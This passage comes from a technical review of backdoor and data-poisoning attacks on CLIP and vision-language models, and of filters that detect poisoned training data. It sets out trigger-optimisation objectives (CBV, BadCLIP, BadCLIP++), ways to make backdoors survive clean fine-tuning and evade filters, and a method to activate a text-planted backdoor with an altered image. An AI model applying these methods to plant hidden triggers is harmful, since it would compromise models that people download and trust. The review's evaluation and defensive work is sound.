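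At a poisoning rate of 5%, Guo and colleagues measured these success rates on captioning:

| Model | CBV | Five older clean-label methods | Four dirty-label backdoors |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 85.8% | 7.4–11.5% | 91.8–94.9% |
| MiniGPT-v2 | 83.8% | 6.6–12.0% | 89.1–94.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 84.1% | 7.2–12.5% | 89.2–93.8% |
| InstructBLIP | 87.7% | 9.5–14.6% | 88.5–94.8% |

CBV succeeded 84–86% of the time on questions about pictures. Removing the text guidance lowered its success rate on LLaVA-1.5 from 85.8% to 74.5%. At a poisoning rate of 2%, the success rate was about 60%.

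The reported gap between CBV and the older methods may be somewhat too large, because the team ran the older methods with uniform settings and did not tune each one for captioning. The team also doesn't report an attack success rate (ASR) for a model trained on clean data. That baseline matters because the trigger, a pattern computed to weaken the match between a picture and its caption, could cause some errors without any backdoor, and the team counted an attack as successful whenever the target word appeared in the output. If the older methods used the same trigger, their low scores suggest that such errors were rare.

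Even if the figures are right, poisoning 5% of an instruction set the size of LLaVA's, with 158,000 examples, would mean altering 7,900 pictures. The publisher of a dataset could alter that many, but someone who contributes a few web pages could not.

### A replication that found almost no effect

In September 2026, Li and colleagues tested their filter against attacks including CBV. CBV succeeded only 4.4% of the time with no defence and 6.8% of the time after filtering, so this test can't show whether the filter protects a model against CBV.

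They don't explain the low score in their appendices. They say they followed the original attack settings and checked that each attack worked before testing defences, which is hard to reconcile with 4.4%. They trained on COCO pictures and VQA v2 questions, as the original work did, but don't name the model they attacked. They also don't state the size of the training set, but their detection percentages for CBV are consistent with 5,000 examples, 250 of them poisoned.

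If that reconstruction is right, the number of poisoned examples is one possible explanation. COCO has more than 80,000 training pictures, so 5% is over 4,000. Guo and colleagues give their poisoning rate but not how many pictures it represents, so the two teams may have poisoned the same share of their data but very different numbers of pictures. But Shadowcast worked with 50 examples, so some clean-label attacks can succeed with few.

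The teams may also have trained different parts of the model or computed the trigger differently. Li and colleagues say their version trains on several tasks together, which could weaken a backdoor that the original team measured on one task at a time. Either team's code could also contain a mistake. General inexperience is a poor explanation, since Li's group got Shadowcast to work at 97%.

The two teams could settle the dispute fairly easily by training the same named model on the same poisoned pictures and reporting its ASR beside that of a clean model. Until someone does this, CBV's success rate could be anywhere between the two teams' results. A team that relies on public instruction sets should still plan for clean-label backdoors, because the consequences of being wrong are serious, but it shouldn't treat 85% as an established figure.

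### What a reviewer can notice

The evidence that people can't see this kind of poison is weaker than the evidence that the attacks work. Xu and colleagues had 11 people rate the answers of poisoned models, and the 185 participants in the main user study by Shan and colleagues rated generated pictures. Neither task measures how often a reviewer would spot a poisoned training example. Guo and colleagues use sample pictures and similarity scores to support their claim that their poison looks natural.

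Reviewers should notice a visible patch if they see it more than once, but a single sticker or logo on a banana looks ordinary. If 300 pictures in a dataset of three million pairs are patched, a random sample of 1,000 pairs has about a 10% chance of including one. Grouping pairs by subject before sampling works much better. If the dataset has 3,000 clean pictures of bananas as well as the 300 patched ones, a page of 50 bananas will show the patch four or five times on average.

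The same grouping helps with suspicious text. Each Shadowcast description fits its picture, but 50 descriptions of one politician would be conspicuous in a small collection of everyday scenes. Some of the captions also argue a point. To make junk food seem healthy, for example, they praise the vitamins, fibre and protein in pictures of salads and fruit. One such caption is unremarkable, but dozens with similar wording would give a careful reader reason to question their source. Nightshade and CBV keep the original captions, so there is no new wording to find.

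Faint alterations are harder to spot. Guo and colleagues observe that older methods can leave visible specks in plain backgrounds, which a reviewer might find by enlarging the picture. CBV avoids this by leaving the background unchanged. Its pictures look natural but differ noticeably from the originals, with an average structural similarity of 0.71 (1 means identical). A reviewer could often see the change by comparing the two versions, so it is worth fetching the originals of pictures taken from a known dataset.

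Reviewers cannot see which features an encoder extracts from a picture, however carefully they look. If an altered photograph of a dog still looks like a dog and has a caption about a dog, a reviewer would be right to approve it based on what is visible. Detecting the alteration requires analyzing the picture with an image encoder, and preferably with several, because alterations computed for one encoder often have less effect on another.

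## What triggers look like and why one pattern works on many images

A trigger can be a sticker, a faint texture, an odd word in a question or an ordinary object such as a surfboard. The model has to learn to respond to the trigger regardless of what else the input contains.

### Why a fixed pattern is easy to learn

A patch is easy to learn because it is the one feature that all the poisoned pictures share. In the worked example of CLIP's loss, the patched church pulled the model towards "banana" with a strength of 0.79. If 1,500 unrelated photographs carry the patch and each pulls that hard, the pulls through the patch add up to 1,185 at the start of training, while the pulls through church shapes add up to only about 8 if ten of the photographs show churches.

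A neural network mixes its features more than this sum suggests, but the patch still predicts the caption far better than anything else in the poisoned pictures.

In the BadCLIP++ paper, Liang and colleagues compared 13 attacks on CLIP, each with 1,500 poisoned pairs among 500,000. A fixed patch reached an attack success rate of 97.0%, while SSBA, which hides a different faint pattern in every picture, reached only 50.3%. WaNet, which bends every picture slightly, is also hard to see but reached 98.4%, so faintness alone doesn't explain SSBA's lower rate.

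### The main families

The last column of this table gives ASRs from the same comparison, where it covered the family.

| Family | Example | ASR on CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | The small square of a BadNets attack | 97.0% |
| Blended image | A pattern laid faintly over the whole picture | 99.6% |
| Warp or filter | A slight bend of the whole picture (WaNet) | 98.4% |
| Rare text | An unusual word or symbol in the question | – |
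| Optimised pattern | A patch computed to resemble "banana" to CLIP (BadCLIP) | 98.8% |
| Ordinary concept | A surfboard in the photograph | – |

These image patterns all work well on undefended CLIP models, but they change the image in different ways. A patch is visible and covers few pixels, so cropping may remove it. A blended pattern or a warp changes the whole image slightly, so part of it survives cropping. The same is true of SIG, which adds a faint, regular ripple and reached an attack success rate of 89.5%.

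Text triggers work in models that take a question or instruction from the user. TrojVQA, an attack on models that answer questions about pictures, combines a patch on the picture with a fixed word in the question, such as "consider". Attackers prefer words that users seldom type, since a common word would set off the backdoor by accident and would appear in many clean training examples, which would weaken its link to the attacker's chosen output.

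Concept triggers require no change to the picture. Shen, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-Guided Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models*, trained a small classifier to score how strongly each training picture shows a chosen concept, such as a surfboard. They inserted a fixed phrase into the captions of pictures that scored above a threshold. The poisoned VLM then added the phrase when it described new pictures of surfboards. Software that cleans input images can't remove this trigger unless it removes the surfboard.

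The second attack makes a VLM describe cats as dogs, although no caption in the poisoned training set mentions a cat. During training, the attack suppresses the internal signals that contribute most to the word "cat". A search of the data for suspicious pictures of cats would find none. Both attacks assume that the attacker controls the training process as well as the data. Even the surfboard attack gives poisoned examples extra weight in the loss, to keep the attack from failing at low poisoning rates. An attacker who could only contribute captions might therefore have less success.

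### Patterns that disturb a clean model

An attacker can also compute a single faint pattern that changes a model's output on most pictures without poisoning anything. This is called a universal adversarial perturbation, and the trigger in CBV is one. Guo and colleagues compute it by looking for the pattern $\delta$ that does most to spoil CLIP's matching of pictures with captions:

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_p\le\rho}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}-\cos\big(\phi(x_i+\delta),\,\psi(y_i)\big)$$

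Here $x_i$ is a picture and $y_i$ its correct caption, $\phi$ and $\psi$ are CLIP's image and text encoders, and $\cos$ is cosine similarity. The same pattern $\delta$ has to work for all $n$ pictures. To keep it faint, its size can't exceed $\rho$, and $p$ sets how that size is measured. An optimizer changes $\delta$ in small steps, in the direction that lowers the similarities, and trims it whenever it exceeds the limit.

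It is not obvious that such a pattern should exist, since pictures differ so much. For a small $\delta$, the encoder's output is approximately

$$\phi(x+\delta)\approx\phi(x)+J(x)\,\delta$$

where the matrix $J(x)$ describes how the output responds to small changes in the picture $x$. The encoder applies the same weights to every picture, so these matrices have a good deal in common. A pattern chosen to exploit what they share moves most embeddings in a similar direction.

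A BadNets patch has almost no effect on a model until an attacker trains the model to respond to it. A universal perturbation can change the output of a model that was never poisoned, so finding a pattern that changes the output on many images doesn't alone prove that anyone tampered with the training data.

Guo and colleagues argue that a pattern with a strong and consistent effect on the encoder is also easier for the model to learn as a trigger, and they compared it with two simpler ones:

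| Trigger | ASR on captioning | ASR on questions about pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Universal perturbation | 84.27% | 82.30% |
| Patch | 78.40% | 77.83% |
| Noise | 74.16% | 72.09% |

The triggers rank in the same order in both tasks, but the paper gives only one figure for each combination, doesn't show how much it varies between training runs, and doesn't name the model. The six-point gap between the perturbation and the patch is therefore modest evidence. Part of the gap could also come from the perturbation's own effect on a clean model. Even plain noise reached 74%, so most of CBV's reported success doesn't depend on the choice of trigger.

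### Triggers that survive later training

Developers often train a downloaded model further on clean data, which weakens most backdoors. Clean data contain no patches, so this training neither penalizes nor reinforces the link between the patch and "banana". The link fades as the weights change for other reasons.

BadCLIP, which Liang and colleagues published in 2023, makes the link harder to lose by choosing the patch carefully. Before poisoning anything, they adjust the patch against a clean CLIP to minimise

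$$L=L_{\text{text}}+\lambda_1\max\big(0,\ D_{\text{banana}}-\lambda_2D_{\text{original}}+\eta\big)$$

$L_{\text{text}}$ is CLIP's usual loss for patched pictures paired with banana captions. $D_{\text{banana}}$ is the distance between the embeddings of patched pictures and those of real bananas, and $D_{\text{original}}$ is the distance between the embeddings of patched pictures and those of the same pictures without the patch. The margin $\eta$ sets how much closer the patched pictures should be to bananas than to their originals, and $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are weights.

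The text term brings the embeddings of patched pictures close to those of banana captions before poisoning begins, so the poisoned data need to change the weights only slightly. This leaves less for a defender to detect or undo. The image term brings the patched pictures' embeddings close to those of real banana pictures. Clean training data include banana pictures with correct captions, so further training keeps that region of the embedding space tied to the word "banana" and preserves the backdoor.

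To test each term, poisoned models were fine-tuned on 100,000 clean pairs with CleanCLIP, the repair method of Bansal and colleagues. The attack success rate (ASR) afterwards was 74.5% for a patch made with only the text term, 65.2% with only the image term and 87.6% with both. Choosing which pictures to poison raised it to 89.6%. The ASR of a plain patch fell from 96.3% before fine-tuning to 17.1% after.

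Another BadCLIP experiment supports the reasoning behind the image term. It froze the poisoned image encoder and trained a new classifier on its output, using clean pictures and no captions. The plain patch then succeeded 0.2% of the time and the BadCLIP attack 99.1%. A plain patch moves pictures towards banana captions in the encoder's output, which helps little when the classifier has learned only where the encoder places pictures of bananas. BadCLIP++ repeated this kind of test, and the BadCLIP attack reached 76.0%, still far above the plain patch. A developer who keeps a downloaded encoder and replaces only the classifier is therefore still exposed.

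The patch looks like a banana even to a clean CLIP model, so some of its success may not come from poisoning. The main results table in the BadCLIP paper doesn't give the patch's attack success rate (ASR) on a clean model. The patch's effect without poisoning is probably small, because two newer defences cut BadCLIP's ASR to below 2% while the model kept most of its accuracy.

BadCLIP++ (February 2026) uses a patch that looks like a QR code, covers about 0.5% of the image and appears in random positions. The attacker keeps each original caption and inserts a phrase about bananas, so the image and caption look less mismatched. However, with the old BadCLIP patch, these mixed captions lowered the attack success rate from 98.8% to 63.2%, and to 24.0% after the CleanCLIP defense was applied.

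Three changes make up for what is lost. One term in the trigger's loss function pulls the embeddings of all patched pictures into a tight cluster, and another moves its centre towards the average embedding of real bananas. The attacker also selects pictures whose mixed captions are, on average, close to plain banana captions. An attacker who controls training can also add a loss that holds poisoned pictures and captions together and a penalty on changing weights that matter for ordinary tasks.

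Liang and colleagues also prove a result about why such a backdoor persists. Let $\varepsilon$ be the distance between the centre of the patched pictures and the centre of real bananas, and $m$ the distance between bananas and other pictures. Under their assumptions, if

$$m>\kappa\,\varepsilon$$

then a sufficiently small step of clean training does not make the backdoor worse. The number $\kappa$ measures how unevenly changes in the weights affect different directions in the embedding space. The result holds only near the poisoned model's weights, so it doesn't cover a defence that moves them a long way.

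The measured ASRs show how much depends on control of the training process:

| Attack | No further training | Clean fine-tuning | CleanCLIP | CleanerCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain patch | 97.0% | 64.5% | 17.1% | 38.8% |
| BadCLIP | 98.8% | 92.5% | 89.6% | 1.6% |
| BadCLIP++, poisoned data only | 98.9% | 93.4% | 81.1% | – |
| BadCLIP++, with control of training | 99.99% | 99.99% | 99.98% | 96.3% |

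CleanerCLIP is a later relative of CleanCLIP that also trains on altered captions. When the attacker could only poison data, BadCLIP++ survived CleanCLIP less well than its predecessor did. Its improvement in that setting is better-disguised captions. Its near-perfect persistence requires an attacker who runs the training, so it is mainly a danger to people who download checkpoints.

The paper's abstract claims more than its tables support. It reports an attack success rate (ASR) above 99.90% under 19 defences, with a loss of clean accuracy below 0.8%. Eight of those defences retrain the model or change how it trains, and the ASR stayed above 99.90% under only four of them. It was 96.3% after CleanerCLIP and 0.37% under SafeCLIP, which also reduced clean accuracy to 15.2%. With no defence, the backdoor lowered clean accuracy by 0.77 points. Under the eight defences, the backdoored model scored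 0.9 to 5.7 points below a clean model given the same defence.

At least one row of the comparison also appears to contain a copying mistake. It lists SIG at 80.4% after fine-tuning and 30.9% after CleanCLIP, but the 2023 paper gives 80.4% for SIG with no defence and 30.9% after fine-tuning. These problems don't change the broad finding that a trigger matched to its target outlasts a plain patch, but small differences between attacks in these tables deserve little weight.

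The QR-like pattern also worked better as a physical trigger. BadCLIP++ succeeded in 65.0% of physical tests, compared with 17.9% for a plain patch and 0% for BadCLIP. Liang and colleagues attribute this to the black-and-white design, which keeps its structure through printing, blurring and compression better than a coloured patch does.

### Text, image and combined triggers in VLMs

A VLM receives both a picture and a question, and the question is the easier place for a trigger. *BackdoorVLM* (2025) compares 12 attacks on LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL, using 20,000 clean instruction examples and a poisoning rate of about 1%. Training changed the projector and the language model but left the image encoder frozen. The table covers two of the five attack goals tested: making the model refuse to answer and making it replace one concept with another.

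| Trigger | Refusal, LLaVA | Refusal, Qwen | Replacement, LLaVA | Replacement, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word in the question | 100.0% | 99.9% | 73.0% | 77.5% |
| Patch | 0.0% | 5.2% | 17.1% | 19.9% |
| Blended pattern | 97.3% | 64.3% | 70.2% | 36.3% |
| Patch and word together | 100.0% | 100.0% | 77.5% | 38.8% |

The patch's scores for replacing a concept overstate its effect, because those models also replaced the concept for 11.2% and 7.9% of inputs without the trigger. Blended patterns did far better than patches. *BackdoorVLM* attributes this to the blended patterns' size, since they cover the whole picture and a model can recognise them from any part of it.

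A 1% poisoning rate means only about 200 poisoned examples. At 5%, or about 1,000 examples, the patch caused refusals 99.3% of the time with the image encoder still frozen. A patch attack that fails at a low rate therefore doesn't show that a model is immune to patches, because the attacker may have planted too few poisoned examples.

Although every poisoned training example in the combined attacks contained both a patch and a word, LLaVA refused 100% of the time when given the word alone and never when given the patch alone. Replacing a concept depends more on the picture, and the patch did help in a few of those attacks. Dual-Key, for example, succeeded on LLaVA 22.6% of the time with the text trigger, 9.7% with the image trigger and 36.4% with both.

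*BackdoorVLM* attributes the imbalance to VLMs giving more weight to instructions than to visual evidence. It probably also matters that a trigger word enters the language model as the same vector every time, while the image encoder mixes a patch with whatever surrounds it. A combined trigger in the training data may leave a backdoor that needs only the word. A defender who tests the model by pasting the patch onto pictures and asking neutral questions would then conclude that it is clean.

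### A text trigger activated through an image

An attacker can also plant a backdoor through text and later activate it with an image, even if no training image contained a trigger. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) call this backdoor infection in *Under the Skin*. It works because many VLMs convert an image into vectors that the language model processes like words. In their example, the word "OpenAI" makes a poisoned model answer "Stupid". To get the same answer with an image, the attacker alters a photograph so that at least one of its vectors closely resembles the vector for "OpenAI", then asks the model an ordinary question about the photograph.

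To find the alteration $\delta$, the attacker solves

$$\max_{\delta}\ S\big(P(E(x+\delta)),\,h\big)$$

where $E$ is the image encoder, $P$ is the projector, $h$ is the vector for the trigger word and $S$ measures how closely the image's vectors match it. The calculation leaves out the language model, by far the largest part of most VLMs. For a LLaVA with 13 billion parameters, each step took about a twentieth of the computation of a search through the whole model.

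The method assumes that the attacker knows the model's architecture, all its parameters and the original trigger. Someone who planted a backdoor in a model with public weights, or their accomplice, would know these things, but a stranger who can only send queries to a company's server would not.

Wang and colleagues used text alone to plant backdoors in 13 VLMs, combining four kinds of trigger with four kinds of malicious behaviour. They measured success relative to the original trigger:

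$$\frac{\text{ASR}_{\text{image}}-\text{ASR}_{\text{none}}}{\text{ASR}_{\text{text}}-\text{ASR}_{\text{none}}}$$

A score of 1 means the image worked as well as the trigger word, and 0 means it had no effect. Most scores were above 0, and some were above 1. In 12 of the 16 combinations, the effect grew as more of the image's vectors carried the trigger.

Finding alterations to real photographs was less reliable. In a test of eight poisoned models with 100 photographs each, the method found working alterations within 500 steps for five models, succeeding on 4 to 100 photographs depending on the model. It found none for the two LLaVA models with 7 billion parameters.

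The comparisons also don't show how much of the effect comes from the backdoor, since they all use poisoned models. An attacker who knows the weights can often compute a picture that makes even a clean model misbehave. This could also explain some of the effect here, because the direct search through the whole model found working pictures for three of the eight models without using the trigger word's vector. Running the same altered pictures on clean copies of the models would show how much the backdoor contributes.

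Wang and colleagues suggest using models in which the language model gets image information through a separate mechanism, cross-attention, instead of receiving image and word vectors in one sequence. Their preliminary results indicate that this helps, but it may reduce performance, and an attacker could adapt to it. The choice is also made when the model is built, so it is of little help to someone who has already downloaded one.

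A developer should test each type of input a model accepts, first separately and then in combination. Blocking a known trigger word leaves the backdoor in the weights, and an altered picture may still activate it. This can happen even if the developer finds no suspicious pictures in the training data, because the attacker may have poisoned only the text.

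## Filtering the training set

A filter is a program that scores every training example for signs of poisoning and removes the most suspicious ones. It can go through millions of pairs and analyse each picture with an image encoder. Filtering takes five steps:

1. Choose a score that should be higher for poisoned examples than for clean ones.
2. Rank all the examples by that score.
3. Decide how many of the top-ranked examples to remove.
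4. Train the model on the rest.
5. Measure the new model's attack success rate (ASR) and its accuracy on clean inputs.

The third step is difficult because the developer doesn't know how many examples are poisoned, if any, and the fifth because the developer doesn't know the attacker's trigger. One workaround is to plant some harmless poisoned examples before filtering, then check how many the filter removes and whether their trigger still works.

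Researchers describe a filter by its recall (the share of poisoned examples it removes) and its false positive rate (the share of clean examples it removes).

### Checking captions against pictures

The simplest filter uses a clean CLIP model to compute the cosine similarity between each picture and its caption, and removes the pairs with the lowest similarity. Many developers already do this to remove bad captions. It works well against obviously mismatched pairs. When Li and colleagues used it to remove about 5% of a web dataset, it caught 97.4% of the poisoned pairs from a patch backdoor attack and all of those from a targeted attack.

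The filter caught only 26.3% of the BadCLIP++ pairs, whose captions keep the original text and add a phrase about the target. A single similarity score covers the whole caption, so the accurate part can keep the score high despite the false phrase.

*VDC* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) checks the content in more detail by generating questions about a picture, having a multimodal language model answer them, and scoring how far the answers conflict with the picture's label. In tests by Li and colleagues, VDC caught 89.7% of the BadCLIP++ pairs, probably because separate questions can expose one false phrase in an otherwise accurate caption.

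But VDC also removed 31% of the clean pairs in that dataset. Web captions often mention things that the picture doesn't show, such as the photographer's name or the occasion, and a strict check is likely to treat these as errors. On COCO, whose captions were written to describe the pictures, VDC removed about 10% of the clean pairs.

Both filters judge each pair separately, so they have little to work with when every caption is true.

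### Looking for isolated pictures

Local-density detection uses a CLIP model's image embeddings, not the captions, and measures how far each picture is from its nearest neighbours in a small random batch. A poisoned CLIP model places pictures with the trigger patch close to one another and away from ordinary pictures. A small random batch contains few or no other patched pictures, so a patched picture's nearest neighbours in the batch are unusually far away.

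The simplified local outlier factor (SLOF) measures this isolation:

$$\text{SLOF}(x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{o\in N_k(x)}\frac{d_k(x)}{d_k(o)}$$

$N_k(x)$ is the set of the $k$ pictures nearest to picture $x$, and $d_k(x)$ is the distance from $x$ to the furthest of them. Each fraction divides $d_k(x)$ by the same distance for one neighbour. A picture in an evenly spaced group scores about 1, and a picture that is more isolated than its neighbours scores higher. Using $d_k(x)$ alone would flag every rare subject.

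The detector's developers released its code in 2025, and Ecosyste.ms' *detect-clip-backdoor-samples* reproduces the documentation. The code compares images within a random batch of training data. Its example sets $k$ to 16 and uses DAO, a variant of SLOF that also accounts for the number of directions in which the nearby images spread out.

The number of poisoned pictures in a batch makes a large difference. At a poisoning rate of 0.01%, the probability that a poisoned picture in a batch of 1,024 is the only one is $0.9999^{1023}$, or about 90%. In an illustrative case, $d_{16}$ is 0.2 for clean pictures and 0.6 for an isolated patched one, and patched pictures are closer to one another than to clean pictures.

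| Poisoning rate | Other poisoned pictures in the batch | Poisoned among the 16 nearest | SLOF of a patched picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1 | 0 | 3 |
| 1% | 10 | 10 | 1.75 |
| 10% | 102 | 16 | About 1 |

At a 1% poisoning rate, ten of a patched picture's 16 neighbours are as isolated as the picture itself and contribute a ratio of 1 each, while the six clean neighbours contribute 3 each. The average is 28/16, or 1.75, which still stands out. At 10%, all 16 neighbours are poisoned, so the patched pictures form their own cluster and the score no longer distinguishes them from clean pictures.

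The developers nevertheless reported successful detection at a poisoning rate of 10%, possibly because they used a small set of clean reference pictures. The documentation recommends this when the poisoning rate is too high for the default comparison within a batch. If all the reference pictures are clean, a patched picture has no poisoned neighbours at any poisoning rate. The poisoned pictures may also have been less tightly grouped than in this example. For a developer who fears heavy poisoning, clean reference data is a safer choice than the default.

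The same calculation limits the batch size. According to the documentation, larger batches work better because they give a better estimate of how densely ordinary images lie. But at a poisoning rate of 0.01%, a batch of 160,000 would contain 16 poisoned images on average, enough to fill a patched image's whole neighbourhood.

The developers measured detection by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned example scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing gives 50%. They reported nearly perfect AUC for most triggers and encoders, but only about 71% for a clean-label attack on ViT-B/16, a transformer that processes a picture in squares of 16 × 16 pixels. This is probably because CLIP learns little from a patch on correctly captioned bananas, so its representations of the patched images stay close to those of other banana images.

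Even with a high AUC, many clean pairs can rank above the poisoned ones. At an AUC of 99%, an average of 1% of the clean pairs rank above each poisoned pair, which is 30,000 pairs in a dataset of three million. At 71%, the number is 870,000, so a developer who removed the top 10% of the ranking could expect to miss many of the poisoned pairs.

The detector can process about three million pairs in 15 minutes on four A100 graphics processors, not counting the time needed to train its encoder. According to the documentation, the encoder should be a CLIP model trained on the same images being inspected, so the developer has to train a model on the suspect data, filter the data, and then train again.

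### Looking for examples that work together

TraceGuard, the filter that Li and colleagues published in September 2026, doesn't need a model trained on the suspect data. They reason that for a few hundred poisoned examples to change a model that also learns from many more clean ones, the poisoned examples' effects on the weights have to add up. An attacker can make each example look ordinary, but the attack weakens if the examples push the model in unrelated directions.

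Let $J$ measure how strongly the trained model shows the behaviour the attacker wants. Poisoning changes it by

$$\Delta J=R+\epsilon\sum_{z}I(z)$$

where $\epsilon$ is the poisoning rate and $z$ is a pattern that poisoned examples share, such as a patch, a phrase or a false association between two subjects. The influence $I(z)$ is the share of poisoned examples with that pattern multiplied by their average effect on $J$. $R$ covers interactions between examples and the error of the approximation. If $R$ is small and the attacker uses a tenth as many examples, the shared patterns need about ten times as much influence to have the same effect.

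The developer can't calculate $I(z)$ before training, because it depends on the model's weights and on which examples are poisoned. TraceGuard therefore uses six measurements that a public CLIP model can provide:

| Measurement | What it compares | Suspicious if |
|---|---|---|
| Image-to-text support | The example's text with the texts of the ten most similar pictures | Low |
| Text-to-image support | The example's picture with the pictures of the ten most similar texts | Low |
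| Neighbour disagreement | The examples reached by going to similar pictures and then similar texts, and by going in the reverse order | High |
| Image-text support gap | The similarity of the neighbours in one medium with their similarity in the other | High |
| Phrase frequency | The phrases in the text with those in the rest of the dataset | A phrase is common |
| Phrase removal | The image-to-text support before and after deleting a phrase | Deletion raises it a lot |

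Image-to-text support, for example, is

$$S(i)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j\in N(i)}\langle e_i,e_j\rangle$$

where $N(i)$ contains the $k=10$ pictures most similar to picture $i$, and $\langle e_i,e_j\rangle$ is the cosine similarity between the texts of examples $i$ and $j$. To a clean CLIP model, a patched church still looks like a church, so its neighbours have captions about churches. A banana caption is unlike all of them and gets a low score. The last measurement catches a subtler version. If the caption is "a stone church with a ripe banana", deleting "with a ripe banana" makes it much more similar to the neighbours' captions.

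The argument about influence doesn't prove that these measurements will expose an attack. The argument concerns the model being trained, but the measurements come from a different model, which may represent the pictures differently. Clean data also contain repeated phrases and odd combinations. Li and colleagues acknowledge both problems and treat the link between influence and the measurements as a prediction to test.

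They tested this argument by weakening five attacks without changing the number of poisoned examples. The weakest versions succeeded about 10% of the time and the strongest 70–100%. As the attacks grew stronger, the poisoned examples' measurements differed more from those of the clean examples, as expected. But the most useful measurement varied by attack. With the threshold set to flag 5% of clean examples, neighbour disagreement caught 90% of the Shadowcast examples, and phrase frequency caught 58% of the surfboard backdoor examples. No measurement caught more than 28% of the BadCLIP examples.

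TraceGuard therefore combines the measurements into five rankings and counts how many of them place an example in their top 10%. It takes the ranking that agrees best with the others and looks for a cut-off. For each candidate fraction $p$ of the data, it calculates

$$p\,(c-2)$$

where $c$ is the average count above the cut-off minus the average count below it. It chooses the fraction with the highest value, provided that $c$ is at least 1.

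Suppose the top 5% of examples have an average count of 4. Five rankings each flag 10% of the dataset, so the average count across all examples is 0.5, and the other 95% average 0.32. Then $c$ is 3.68 and the value is 0.05 × 1.68, or 0.084. If the top 10% average 3, then $c$ is 2.78 and the value is 0.078, so TraceGuard selects the 5% cutoff over the 10% cutoff.

This first selection is often poor, so a second stage revises it. If many of the selected examples share a phrase that is uncommon in the dataset, TraceGuard can replace the selection with every example containing that phrase. If there is no such phrase, it looks for a small group at the top of a ranking whose values are much more extreme than those just below. For MP-Nav, a targeted attack on VLMs that uses carefully chosen subjects and pictures, the second stage raised recall from 5% to 100% and lowered the false positive rate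 from 20.1% to 4.4%.

### How the filters compare

Li and colleagues tried four filters on 19 attacks. This table gives recall for seven of the attacks and averages for all 19:

| Attack | CLIP score | VDC | Local density | TraceGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch backdoor | 97.4% | 98.4% | 4.8% | 100% |
| BadCLIP | 97.7% | 94.9% | 13.2% | 99.2% |
| BadCLIP++ | 26.3% | 89.7% | 6.3% | 100% |
| Shadowcast | 0% | 14.0% | 50.0% | 100% |
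| Surfboard-style concept backdoor | 7.9% | 14.8% | 3.8% | 100% |
| CBV | 7.6% | 8.0% | 12.8% | 90.0% |
| ToxicTextCLIP | 93.7% | 93.8% | 0% | 91.3% |
| Mean recall, 19 attacks | 36.5% | 46.9% | 7.4% | 98.4% |
| Mean false positive rate, 19 attacks | 4.6% | 23.0% | 3.8% | 5.4% |

The much simpler CLIP-score filter does nearly as well as TraceGuard against dirty-label attacks. TraceGuard's advantage is against attacks in which the text matches, or mostly matches, the image.

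When models were trained on the data that TraceGuard kept, the attacks succeeded at most 1% of the time in 13 of the 19 cases and at most 10% of the time in 17. A few of these cases are weak evidence that filtering helps, because the attack hardly worked to begin with. For example, one attack on image encoders succeeded 0.02% of the time before filtering.

A better test compares the filter with removing the same number of examples at random, since a smaller dataset can weaken an attack by itself. Li and colleagues did this for three attacks, with three training runs each. BadCLIP++ had an attack success rate of 88.8% after random removal and 4.2% after TraceGuard. For BadCLIP, the rates were 57.5% and 0.06%. This is good evidence that TraceGuard removed the examples that made the attacks work.

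The results for the patch backdoor are much less informative. The ASR fell by 37.5 points after TraceGuard removed every poisoned pair, but by 62.5 points after the density detector removed fewer than one in twenty of them. Most of the changes reported for this attack are multiples of 12.5 points, which is what a test on only eight pictures would produce. A team that retrains a model to check a filter needs hundreds of triggered test inputs and preferably several training runs.

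Filtering also lowered accuracy on clean inputs, by 18.8 points for Shadowcast and 14.2 for MP-Nav. False positives were not the main cause, because accuracy still fell from 90.2% to 69.7% when the team removed only the poisoned Shadowcast examples that TraceGuard had found and kept every clean one. The poisoned examples apparently also taught the model something useful, and losing them can matter in a small fine-tuning set.

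### Why two studies disagree about local density

The density detector scored nearly perfectly in its developers' study, but in the study by Li and colleagues it removed 4.8% of the patched pairs and 4.95% of the clean ones, no better than removing pairs at random.

The amount of poison is probably not the reason. Their percentages imply about 500 patched pairs among 100,000, or 0.5%. A batch of 1,024 would then contain about five, well below the 16 neighbours the detector considers. The amount of poison would have mattered if the team had searched the whole dataset for neighbours, because all 16 could then be patched.

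The encoder is a more likely explanation. The detector needs a CLIP model that has already learned the backdoor and therefore separates patched pictures from the rest. A clean CLIP places a patched church among the other churches. Li and colleagues don't name the encoder they used for the detector, but they say they followed official implementations where these existed, which would mean training a CLIP model on the poisoned data. However, their comparison is meant for a developer who filters before training, and nine of the attacks target VLMs, where no CLIP model trained on the poisoned pictures would normally be available.

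Another of their experiments fits this explanation. They used a clean CLIP model to measure how close each picture was to its nearest neighbours. At a threshold that flagged 5% of clean pictures, this density score caught between 3% and 7% of the poisoned ones in four of five attacks, which is about as bad as the detector's performance in their main comparison.

This doesn't prove that they used a clean encoder there. Running the detector twice on the same patched dataset, once with a public CLIP and once with a CLIP trained on that dataset, would settle the question with little effort. Until then, the 4.8% is weak evidence against the detector as its developers designed it, but it is a good reason not to use a downloaded clean encoder to avoid the first training run.

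### Where TraceGuard fails

TraceGuard's average recall of 98.4% is a poor predictor of its recall on a particular dataset, because the program tends to find either nearly all of an attack's examples or almost none. In the main comparison, it found every BadCLIP++ example at a poisoning rate of about 0.3%. In a separate test on newly drawn samples of the data, it found none at the four nonzero poisoning rates below 5%, although it removed 10% of the data each time, and it found all of them at a rate of 20%.

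Li and colleagues don't explain the contradiction at low rates. It may arise because TraceGuard compares several candidate sets and removes only one, so a small change in the data could lead it to choose a set with no poison in it.

When a dataset contains several attacks, the TraceGuard filter can catch one and miss most of another. In a test with patch and BadCLIP++ examples together, it caught 100% of the BadCLIP++ examples but only 4.7% of the patched ones. With two more attacks added, it caught at least 90% of the patched examples but less than 1% of the BadCLIP++ ones. A developer could run the filter again on the remaining data, but nobody seems to have tested whether that finds the examples it missed. Recall can also vary from nearly 100% to nearly zero depending on the choice of public encoder.

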